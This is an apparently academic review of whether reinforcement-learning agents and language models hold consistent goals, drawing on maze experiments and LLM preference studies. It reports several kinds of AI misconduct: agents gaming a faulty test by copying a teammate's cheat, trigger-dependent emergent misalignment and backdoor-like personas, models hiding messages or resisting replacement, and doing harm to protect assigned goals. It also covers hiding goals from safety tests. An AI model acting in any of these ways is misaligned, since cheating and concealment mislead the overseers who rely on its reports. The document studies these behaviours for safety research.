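A researcher could also try to infer an agent's ranking of outcomes from its critic's estimates of future reward rather than its behavior. In CoinRun this would have been misleading, because the critic's estimates were highest beside the permeable end wall, but the policy went straight through the wall.

Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's estimates over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference at any stage. In training, the episode always ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so nothing required the critic's estimates to match the policy's behavior beyond that point.

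After training, the critic doesn't affect the agent's moves. A ranking based on the critic's estimates may help explain how the policy developed, but it doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do. The rest of the evidence in this section therefore concerns rankings based on the agent's choices.

### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. The agent then preferred a yellow gem to a red line in 89% of trials, so it seemed to rank colour above shape. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to find out why.

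Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed that shrinking the maze picture for the agent made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The original agent may sometimes have gone for the gem because it couldn't see the line. They redrew the objects to be always visible, and used 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends so that neither object could block the way to the other. Most of their first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference.

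They then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how computers store colour. Each picture has a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green channel, and both work equally well in training. Suppose an agent uses only one channel, the background is black, and it prefers lines when it can see both objects:

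| Channel the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Sees only the gem, takes the gem | Sees both, takes the line |
| Red | Sees both, takes the line | Sees only the gem, takes the gem |

The agent that uses the green channel appears to prefer colour in one test and shape in the other, but it ranks the objects consistently: green line, yellow gem, red line. An agent can thus have one ranking of objects even when it has no general preference between colour and shape.

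Real agents do not fit this pattern as neatly. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line, which was less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A ranking measured in one agent may therefore not hold for another with the same training.

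### One score for each object

Brown and Young directly tested for a consistent ranking. Their agents learned to reach objects in three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents each trained on one kind of object, and 96 copies of these agents then trained on a second kind. They later added 190 agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward, bringing the total to 298.

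The 276 test pairs came from 24 objects, some of them in a new colour or one of two new shapes. The researchers recorded which object of each pair the agent reached first in random 8-by-8 mazes. They then gave each object a score V, as chess federations do with players:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B)) / 400))

Suppose a cross scores 200 points more than a ring, and the ring scores 100 more than a diamond. The formula gives the cross a 76% chance against the ring and the ring a 64% chance against the diamond. It must then give the cross an 85% chance against the diamond. If the agent usually chose the diamond over the cross, no set of scores could fit all three results.

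Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, averaged across all agents, including those trained with distractors. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had never been rewarded for choosing among most of these objects.

The figure excludes pairs where the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than 10 percentage points. This is reasonable because the direction of a near-tie means little, but it also removes cases where an agent had no clear ranking. Some of the remaining errors may be due to chance. When an agent has no real preference, the gap between two objects' shares over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 10 points, so gaps just over the threshold are unreliable.

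Even if a set of scores predicts an agent's choices well, the agent may not value colour and shape separately. Brown and Young modelled each object's value to an agent as the sum of a score for its colour and a score for its shape. This predicted the agents' choices less accurately than giving each object its own score. The average divergence from the observed choices was 0.125 with summed scores and 0.092 with separate ones, compared with 0.368 when assuming every outcome was equally likely. Some objects were therefore worth more or less to an agent than the sum of their colour and shape scores.

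### What earlier training leaves behind

How much these agents preferred shape to colour depended on the shape. Among the features used as goals, they preferred crosses most and black, the colour of the walls, least. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's scores from its training history. In its simplest form, training on a goal raises the value of every other object in proportion to how similar the network treats the two objects as being:

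value of object = value of goal × similarity(object, goal) / similarity(goal, goal)

The researchers estimated the similarities from the agents' choices. Using these estimates, the model predicts that an agent trained on red crosses will value a blue cross at 63% of a red cross and a red diamond at 29%. It predicts that an agent trained on red diamonds will value a blue diamond and a red cross each at about 42% of a red diamond. The model captures the difference between the two agents but understates how strongly the one trained on red diamonds preferred red.

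The agents also kept some of their earlier values. One trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses came to value crosses, but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Earlier values could also hinder new ones. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to prefer red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The agent trained on both could already find red crosses by their colour, so it had less need to learn their shape.

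When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Across all the agents, though, order mattered less than what the agent had been trained on in earlier stages. The full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred for 79.0% of pairs, compared with 78.6% for a version that ignored the order and 71.7% for a version that used only the last stage of training.

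Each of these agents was trained with only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that comparing many related training histories serves a similar purpose to repeating each one with different seeds. That argument holds for their averages, but the findings of Ramanauskas and Şimşek are a reason for caution about the individual examples, such as the agent that preferred red to diamonds.

### Can both results be right?

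Mini and colleagues compared one object with one place and looked at how the agent's choice varied with the maze layout, whereas Brown and Young compared many objects and averaged over layouts. Averaging can produce a consistent ranking even when individual choices depend on the layout.

A hypothetical agent chooses among crosses, rings and diamonds. In open mazes, it takes the cross over the ring, the ring over the diamond and the cross over the diamond 90% of the time. In winding mazes, it makes each of these choices only 30% of the time, so its ranking is reversed. If half the mazes are of each kind, it follows the open-maze ranking in 60% of episodes for every pair. A tester who pooled the mazes would find a consistent ranking that correctly predicted every held-out pair, even though it was backwards in half the mazes. This is an inference about what the method could miss, and Brown and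 Young did not report that their agents behaved this way.

Layout can also affect which object an agent chooses by changing distances, since an agent with a single ranking may take a less valued object that is nearer. A layout change that alters the choice counts against a single ranking only if the distance to each object stays the same.

Researchers could test this with Brown and Young's agents by placing two objects the same number of steps away and changing one feature of the layout at a time, such as the straight-line distance to one object, the part of the maze where both objects lie, or the number of turns on the way. They would first check that the agent could reach each object when it was the only one in such a maze. Then they would fit the scores in one kind of maze and use them to predict choices in another. With 100 episodes for each kind, a shift from 60% to 40% in how often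 the agent chose the cross would be nearly three times the standard error. Repeating the test with several random seeds would show whether the shift was specific to one agent.

Researchers could also measure how many extra steps an agent will take to reach a preferred object. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a cross eight steps away and a ring five steps away, and between that ring and a diamond three steps away. If a single utility function of object and distance determines its choices, it should also be indifferent between the cross at eight steps and the diamond at three, whatever the shape of the maze.

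If scores from open mazes predicted choices in winding mazes as well as in new open ones, the agents would have one ranking for both kinds. If the order reversed in winding mazes, they would have a separate ranking for each kind. Testing shard theory's more specific prediction, about gems in blue rooms and coins in red ones, would require new agents that had found crosses only in open mazes and rings only in winding ones.

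## Evidence from language models: do preferences hold across contexts?

Researchers have also fitted scores like Brown and Young's to language models, using written outcomes in place of crosses and rings. They disagree about whether a model has one ranking of outcomes or a different one for each context. If it has a single ranking, a tester can measure it with plain questions and use it to predict what the model will choose in another context, such as writing a news article. If the ranking changes with context, the tester can predict choices only in contexts similar to the one tested.

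A change in behaviour doesn't by itself show a change in how an agent ranks its options. A lawyer may argue for a harsh sentence one week and a lenient one the next, while wanting to win for the client both times. Each result below therefore has at least two interpretations, and choosing between them requires a further experiment.

### One utility function for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 language models, none newer than December 2024, which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each question several times and in both orders, because models that had no clear preference often answered "A" whichever outcome came first. The researchers interpreted this habit as indifference, and averaging over the two orders turns it into a 50% preference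 for each outcome.

They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts the gap between the two means into a probability. If x's mean is 1 higher and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

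The fit improved as models became more capable. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer and fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

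Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates, meaning how much of one thing a model valued as much as a given amount of another. They found that the utility of N units of something usually followed a curve of the form a × ln N + b, and calculated the rates from these curves. By this method, GPT-4o valued roughly ten lives in the United States as much as one life in Japan.

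To test whether the rankings were robust, the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and changed the labels on the options. They also put the questions after long, unrelated records of software repair. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across all these changes. These checks show that the rankings stay much the same when someone asks the question differently, but they don't cover choices that are part of a task the model is doing.

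### The same choice inside a task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models' preferences hold across contexts. They gave the models pairs of outcomes and asked them to choose between them while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, "neutral" context, the models saw only the question. The models could reason for a few paragraphs before choosing. This experiment and a second one on countries produced more than 1.2 million choices in total.

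The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed. The correlation between the rankings in two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Outcomes still shifted by about 2.5 places on average between two contexts, and 60.8% of them changed rank significantly between at least one pair. World events, which included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, were the most stable. Outcomes involving animals, human lives and the model's own survival moved more. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions, but it did so for none of them in the neutral, news and Reddit contexts.

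The researchers measured exchange rates by setting the utility of "no change" to 0 and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. If preventing a death had a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million a utility of 1.5, the rate would be 2. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest of the five rates by the smallest. The median ratio across pairs averaged 2.47 over the models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

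The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts. The typical change from one context to another was a factor of 1.55. Random error also tends to widen the gap between the largest and smallest of five estimates, and a rate becomes very unstable when the outcome in the denominator is worth little more than no change. Mazeika and colleagues found that utility grew with the logarithm of the number of lives rather than in proportion to it, so the figure does not mean that a model would trade 2.47 times as many lives.

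The experiment on countries better shows how much of the variation is noise. Trhlik and colleagues asked which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes", a more interesting culture or a higher life expectancy. Changing the context significantly altered Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, or 37%. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10%, and changing the randomness of the model's sampling did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance.

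Context clearly affects the answers, but a model with a fixed goal could still answer this way. If it always wants to help the user write a suitable piece, it will choose what suits Reddit in a Reddit post and what suits a teacher in an essay. The questions about countries give this reading some support. Two of the six concerned life expectancy and democracy, which have standard measures, yet context significantly changed the choices in 31% of those comparisons. If a model changes its answer about which country has the higher life expectancy, that is hard to describe as a change in what the model wants. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in preferences from changes in what the model thinks the user expects.

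A tester could separate these two explanations by giving the choice an effect that no reader sees. While writing the post or the essay, the model would also decide which of two charities receives a real donation, and the user would tell it that the decision will not appear in the text. If the exchange rates then agreed across contexts, the earlier differences would have come from writing for different audiences. If the rates still differed by more than they do between paraphrases, the ranking itself would depend on the context.

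Asking a model for its reasons would be quicker than inferring them from its choices, but less reliable. In Freedman and Toni (2026), *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes such as safety and durability. For each model and each kind of decision, the researchers estimated how much weight each attribute carried. The weights predicted 80.4% of the choices between new pairs, so a fixed set of weights explains most choices within one kind of decision. But the attribute that the model named as most important matched the one with the most estimated influence only 61% of the time. Some mismatches may come from errors in the estimated weights, since nobody can observe an attribute's true influence directly.

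### Making one option better

A model might lack a consistent ranking even within a single context. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by varying how good one option was. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list. A statement about receiving a generator, for example, could range from a poor generator to an excellent one. After checking the order with another model, they kept 100 of these sets of seven versions.

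They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the seven versions over the same alternative. A curve passes if it never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

The table shows the share of curves that passed for the models they tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
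|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |

Reasoning helped most models, but GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in both conditions. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply rise with scale, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had claimed.

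The test is very strict about small reversals. If a model chooses the fourth version in 11 of 20 trials and the fifth in 10, the curve fails even if every other step goes up. Small error rates also add up over a curve's six steps. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 41.3% would mean that 86% of steps kept the right order, and a pass rate of 58.6% would mean 91%. On a smoother measure of how closely the best non-decreasing curve fits the data, GPT-5.4 scored 0.88 out of 1 without reasoning and 0.91 with it.

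In another respect the test is lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that chooses world peace over all seven generators passes without responding to their quality. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate. With reasoning, it passed on 80.1% of curves, but only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend. So at least 22% of its curves passed without clear evidence that improving the option affected its choices.

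These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Suppose a model chooses one generator over a kayak 95% of the time and a slightly better generator over the same kayak 90% of the time. The curve falls, but there is no cycle because the model still prefers both generators to the kayak. A cycle would require it to prefer the worse generator to the kayak and the kayak to the better generator. Mazeika and colleagues also drew their triples at random from a varied list, where most choices are easier than those between neighbouring steps on a ladder.

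When GPT-5.4 compared two versions of the same statement directly, it picked the better one 99% of the time without reasoning, so the failures don't mean that the models can't tell which version is better. GPT-5.4 may instead have a preferential gap between a generator and a kayak, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

Ajayi and colleagues reply that models usually made the same choice nearly every time, which looks more like firm preference than indecision. But they had set the models' sampling to be as predictable as possible, so repeating a question mostly produces the same answer. Rewording the questions would be more informative. If a model has a gap, the dips should move or disappear when the tester rewords both statements. If it chooses the worse generator over the kayak and the kayak over the better generator in every wording, no single ranking fits its choices,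 even within one context.

### Misaligned in one context, harmless in another

The evidence so far comes from choices between described outcomes, but context can also change whether a model gives harmful answers. Earlier work found that training a model to write insecure code without warning the user could make it praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked whether common remedies remove the problem or only hide it.

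One remedy is to mix the insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 25.0% were misaligned. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, and only the fish recipes, 20% of the total, were poisonous. None of the model's answers to a user bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were.

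Further training on harmless conversations made misaligned answers rarer but did not remove the difference. After 10,000 examples, the rate of misaligned answers with the coding prompt had fallen to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) had seen a similar dependence on context in the Anthropic model that tried to cheat only in coding tasks, after its later training from human feedback.

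Dubiński and colleagues suggest that such models learn "conditional personas", where different cues bring out different characters. This is close to what shard theory would predict. But a cue doesn't always bring out its persona. Even with the coding prompt, three-quarters of the answers from the model trained on 90% insecure code were not misaligned.

A model with one harmful goal might also behave this way if it hid the goal whenever it suspected a safety test. Chat questions about wishes or quick money look more like a test than a coding job does. But some of the triggers are hard to explain as concealment. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, the trained models almost never gave their name as Hitler, and with the original instruction they nearly always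 did. They also did so at a substantial rate when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character. A model that was hiding a goal would have no obvious reason to reveal it when told to behave normally. The effect varied a lot between training runs, so it may not be typical.

A researcher could test for concealment directly by independently varying whether the prompt asks for a Python string and whether the model has good reason to believe that a safety team will read the answer. A model that hides a fixed goal should behave worse when it thinks nobody is checking, with or without the Python string. If misalignment depends on the Python string but not on the monitoring, the request for a string is changing what the model tends to do. Someone could still say that the model has the fixed aim of answering as it did in similar training examples. That description predicts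 the same answers as a persona triggered by coding cues, so this experiment couldn't distinguish them.

### Cheating after a teammate has cheated

In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training had linked the cue to bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied released models without further training and changed only their input. Each agent had to solve a programming task in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to report the problem if it couldn't complete the task honestly. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by writing code to fit it.

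Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which model looks more honest may also depend on the setting.

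The agents may have kept the same goal after seeing the cheat and changed only their beliefs about how to reach it. An agent could want throughout to get its program accepted, and hold back from cheating only because it thinks cheating isn't allowed or doesn't know how to do it. Seeing a cheat accepted gives it information on both points.

Vaid's other experiments support both parts of this explanation. When lone agents were told that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, but were not shown a cheat, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and were not told this. The statement gave them no method but suggested what would count as success. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no label or author raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, so a method alone also had some effect.

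The label mattered even when the code was the same. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the cheat. They may have discounted the audit because they could run the visible tests themselves and see that the code passed. A warning from an honest teammate was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. Among agents who received the warning, 82% cheated when the record showed that acceptance, compared with 20% when it left the cheat unlabelled.

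Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When this happened in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The higher rate could reflect a lasting change of goal, but those agents could also still see that cheating had worked the first time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The model's weights were the same in every condition, so the difference depended mainly on the earlier conversation.

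To find out whether the goal had changed, a researcher could make cheating useless on the second problem. All the agents, whether or not they had seen the teammate cheat, would learn how to cheat and that hidden tests will now reject any program written to fit the visible ones. An agent that only wants its work accepted should then stop cheating, whatever it saw earlier. Suppose the researcher checked that the agents believed this warning, and those that had seen the cheat still cheated more often than the others. A fixed desire for acceptance could not explain the difference. They might have acquired a new goal, such as doing what teammates do, or they might be repeating a habit. To help distinguish these, the researcher could show them a teammate that solves the second problem honestly. An agent that wants to do what its teammates do should then stop cheating.

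## What a test that separates goals can and cannot show

If an agent always maximises one fixed reward, a tester who can choose its environments can work out almost everything about that reward. Real agents may not be like this, but the ideal case helps separate what a tester learns by experiment from what they have to assume.

### Identifying a fixed reward

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour in one environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked what a tester could learn by choosing the environments too. They assume the agent attaches a fixed reward to each state, such as each square of a maze, and always acts optimally for that reward. The tester can connect the states in any way and sees what the agent would do in each state. The tester also knows how each environment works and how much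 the agent discounts later rewards.

Their method has two stages. The tester first pairs the squares and lets the agent either stay where it is or jump to the other square in the pair. Its choice shows which square it values more. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, halving the number of candidates for the best square each time. The same procedure finds the worst square.

For every other square, the tester then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that puts the agent permanently in either the best square or the worst, with known odds. The tester adjusts the odds to find the point where the agent switches, and each experiment halves the range where that point could lie. In the example of the utility theorem, a 60% chance of a gem fixed the utility of a coin at 0.6 in the same way. With 100 squares, seven experiments find the best, seven find the worst, and six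 more measure the utilities of all the others to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In general, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the tester will accept.

Experiments can't determine the units or zero point of the reward scale, which is harmless. But they also can't rule out that the agent gets the same reward everywhere. Every behavior earns such an agent the same reward, so it could act exactly as a cheese-seeker would. Amin and Singh therefore don't require their method to get this case right. So even under ideal conditions, the tester has to assume that there is a goal to find.

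A tester who can only build walls learns more slowly. In one example, an agent heads for square x from everywhere in a maze. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y when it lies on a shortest route to x. The agent's behavior in a second maze shows that y is rewarding. Its behavior in a third shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. If each step of delay reduced a reward by 20%, y would have to be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about a fifth) as much as x.

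Amin and Singh also simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of some square by more than 5 on average. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible reduced the ambiguity effectively.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an observer who can't choose the tasks and so has no guarantee of identifying the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, the observer can predict the next episode perfectly by copying the last one, even without knowing the agent's goal.

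*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that the assumptions behind the identification result are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. The four views of what an agent has inside it differ on one of these assumptions, that all the agent's choices come from a single fixed reward.

### Three agents with the same score

Suppose a tester puts cheese in one part of a maze and a gem in another, and the agent has time to reach only one of them. The gem is always the same distance away. The cheese is near in half the mazes and far in the other half. Three agents each take the cheese in 100 of 200 episodes:

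- Agent A chooses at random every time.
- Agent B goes for the cheese for 25 episodes, then for the gem for 25, and so on.
- Agent C takes the cheese whenever it is near and the gem whenever it isn't.

The 50% score is correct for all three but doesn't describe any of them well. The tester can tell them apart by running the same maze more than once, recording the order, and changing the mix of mazes.

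| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the cheese when half the mazes are near | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Makes the same choice twice running in one maze | 50% | 96% | 100% |
| Makes the same choice in a near maze and then a far one | 50% | 96% | 0% |
| Takes the cheese when 80% of the mazes are near | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The order of the mazes matters. If the tester runs 25 near mazes and then 25 far ones, B may happen to want the cheese throughout the near mazes and the gem throughout the far ones, which would make it look like C. Alternating near and far mazes prevents this. B also needs memory that lasts from one episode to the next, which an animal has but a maze agent that starts every episode afresh does not.

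If B instead switched at random times, every 25 episodes on average, its score would be much less reliable. B could easily score 35% or 65% over 200 episodes, because it would switch only about eight times. The tester would need many more episodes to see that B's long-run average is 50%.

C's rise from 50% to 80% follows from simple arithmetic:

share taking the cheese = share of near mazes × rate in near mazes + share of far mazes × rate in far mazes

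C's rates are 100% in near mazes and 0% in far ones, so its overall score always equals the share of near mazes. The tester can therefore change the score by choosing different mazes, even though C stays the same. The CoinRun score of Armstrong and colleagues has a similar weakness, because a program that only moved right collected the coin almost as often as their trained agent.

### Designing a more informative test

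C's behaviour still has several possible explanations. C might weigh cheese against gems at a fixed rate per step, have a habit of grabbing nearby cheese, or be unable to navigate to distant cheese. Each change in the table can rule out an explanation of this kind.

| Change to the test | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Vary context and conflict independently | The setting changed the behaviour, and the conflict didn't matter |
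| Remove each goal in turn | The agent can't reach the goal it passes up, or would go the other way regardless |
| Vary distance or value by degrees | The agent always puts one goal first, whatever the cost |
| Repeat episodes in a mixed order | The choices are random, or the goal changes slowly over time |
| Allow "neither" and "both" | The choice exists only because the scoring required one |
| Change an outcome's value | The agent is following a habit |
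| Hold out whole contexts for prediction | The tester has fitted an explanation to choices already seen |

If all the mazes with both cheese and a gem are also larger than the training mazes, the tester can't tell whether the size or the gem drew the agent away from the cheese. Adding large mazes without a gem and small mazes with one would separate the two explanations. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to test 23 language models in 11 simulated workplace scenarios. They independently varied 12 features, such as whether the model's goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether the model faced replacement, and how much irrelevant material it had to read. They measured how each feature changed the odds that the model would do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message from its boss.

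A model that resists shutdown in one scenario may have a goal of self-preservation, or the scenario may be so contrived that it could make the model do almost anything. Varying the threat while keeping everything else the same helps to separate these explanations. When giving the model a goal or creating a conflict made a clear difference, the disapproved behaviour increased in 92% of cases.

Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust their scenarios because the first ones produced almost no misbehaviour. They also warn that such adjustments can bias the results. Suppose a tester keeps adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall whatever the model's goals are, because the tester selected a version that happened to score high with the threat in place. To reduce this bias, the researchers judged each adjustment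 on random combinations of the 12 features.

An agent that never takes far cheese may be unable to reach it, so the tester should also run the far mazes without the gem to see whether it can. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a similar check by scoring their agents on the proxy goal as well as the intended one. Agents that failed at the intended goal could still pursue the proxy, so they had not just become incompetent.

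Removing a goal also provides a baseline. The language model in the grid-world study usually took a useless key that lay on one of two equally short routes. This could reflect attraction to the key or an existing preference for that route. Comparing how often the model takes the same route in an identical grid without the key would help separate the two. The study ran such grids and found that the model reached its goal in 75.5% of runs without the key and 71.4% with it. It also mirrored and rotated ordinary grids and found no significant change in performance, which counts against a simple preference for one direction.

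Moving the cheese one step at a time shows how far away it must be before C gives it up. Moving the gem can then separate two of the explanations. If C weighs every step equally, bringing the gem three steps closer should shorten that distance by three steps. If C grabs any cheese within a certain range, moving the gem should not change the distance.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, varied value in a similar way. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a set of 252 conflicts, made from 14 goals and 18 harms, in which it could protect a goal only by doing harm. The model had already rated the importance of each goal and the severity of each harm in answer to separate questions. Together, the two ratings explained 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fitting, compared with 23% for importance and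 30% for severity alone. When the researchers left out a whole goal, the ratings still explained 54%. A model like this neither always protects its goal nor always avoids harm, although almost half of the variation remains unexplained.

In CoinRun, the episode ends when the agent touches the coin, so the test can't show whether the agent would have gone on to the wall. Brown and Young recorded "neither" when an agent reached no object within 200 steps, and otherwise recorded only the first object it reached. An agent that had both goals would therefore look the same as one that had only the goal it reached first.

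Leaving out "neither" can be even more misleading. Jaipersaud and Creager presented 94 of their conflicts in several ways. The model described its next action in a sentence, chose an action from a list of software tools, or had to discover the conflict by reading a mailbox.

| | Did harm | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answer | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| Choice of tool | 74% | 13% | 13% |
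| Mailbox | 3% | 13% | 84% |

The model did harm far less often with the mailbox than with the list of tools, but it refused equally often in both, and with the mailbox it usually never reached a decision. The harm rates alone therefore don't show that it was more scrupulous with the mailbox. Among the mailbox runs that ended in harm or refusal, about one in six ended in harm, compared with 85% for the list of tools. So the model's preference may have changed as well, but these mailbox runs are a small and possibly unusual group. The classification, done by another language model, is also imperfect. One of the researchers agreed with it on 25 of 30 mailbox runs.

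Psychologists separate goals from habits by making an outcome less valuable, a method called devaluation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) links this to the way a goal combines with new knowledge about the world. A tester can also change whether an action would work. Järviniemi and colleagues did this and found only small effects on misbehaviour, which is some evidence that the models weren't strongly guided by consequences. However, the researchers don't know whether the models noticed the change. The scenarios often described a threat or conflict over several paragraphs but indicated more subtly whether an action would succeed. A tester should therefore first check that the agent has noticed the change.

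**Holding out whole contexts.** A tester who studies C only in near mazes will predict its choices perfectly in new near mazes and wrongly in every far one. Holding out a random selection of near mazes wouldn't expose the mistake. In a stricter procedure, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) studied manipulation by language models in five environments, then added a sixth and registered predictions before running it. Brown and Young held out a whole kind of training history. They fitted their model to agents trained on one goal, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained on two.

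These changes needn't make a test large. Two sizes of maze, with the cheese at five distances and the gem either present or absent, give 20 kinds of episode. Adding a maze of each size with only the gem brings the total to 22. At 20 repeats each, that is 440 episodes, while Brown and Young ran 27,600 for every agent. Building enough different contexts is harder. Järviniemi and colleagues found it difficult to design scenarios in which all 12 features made sense, and they consider this the main limit on the strength of their evidence.

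### Which conclusions survive without a single goal

Even if an agent has no unified goal, a tester can refute a specific claim that it has one. If C fetches distant cheese when there is no gem but passes it up when there is one, then the claim "This agent goes for the cheese whenever it can reach it" is false of C, whether C has a utility function, two shards or a list of rules.

A tester can also record how an agent's choices vary with context. Reporting that C takes all of the near cheese and none of the far cheese is better than reporting that it takes half the cheese, and it doesn't require a theory of what C wants. Averages can hide such differences. Dubiński and colleagues found that the overall rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code in training. But when they offered to grant the model one wish, the rate peaked at an intermediate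 share and then fell. They trained six models at each of three shares to check that this wasn't noise.

A tester can use such a map to predict choices within the tested range, just as an observer can predict choices in a repeated task without knowing the reward. But the tests have to cover that range closely enough. Asking the wish question only with the smallest and largest shares of insecure code would have missed the peak between them.

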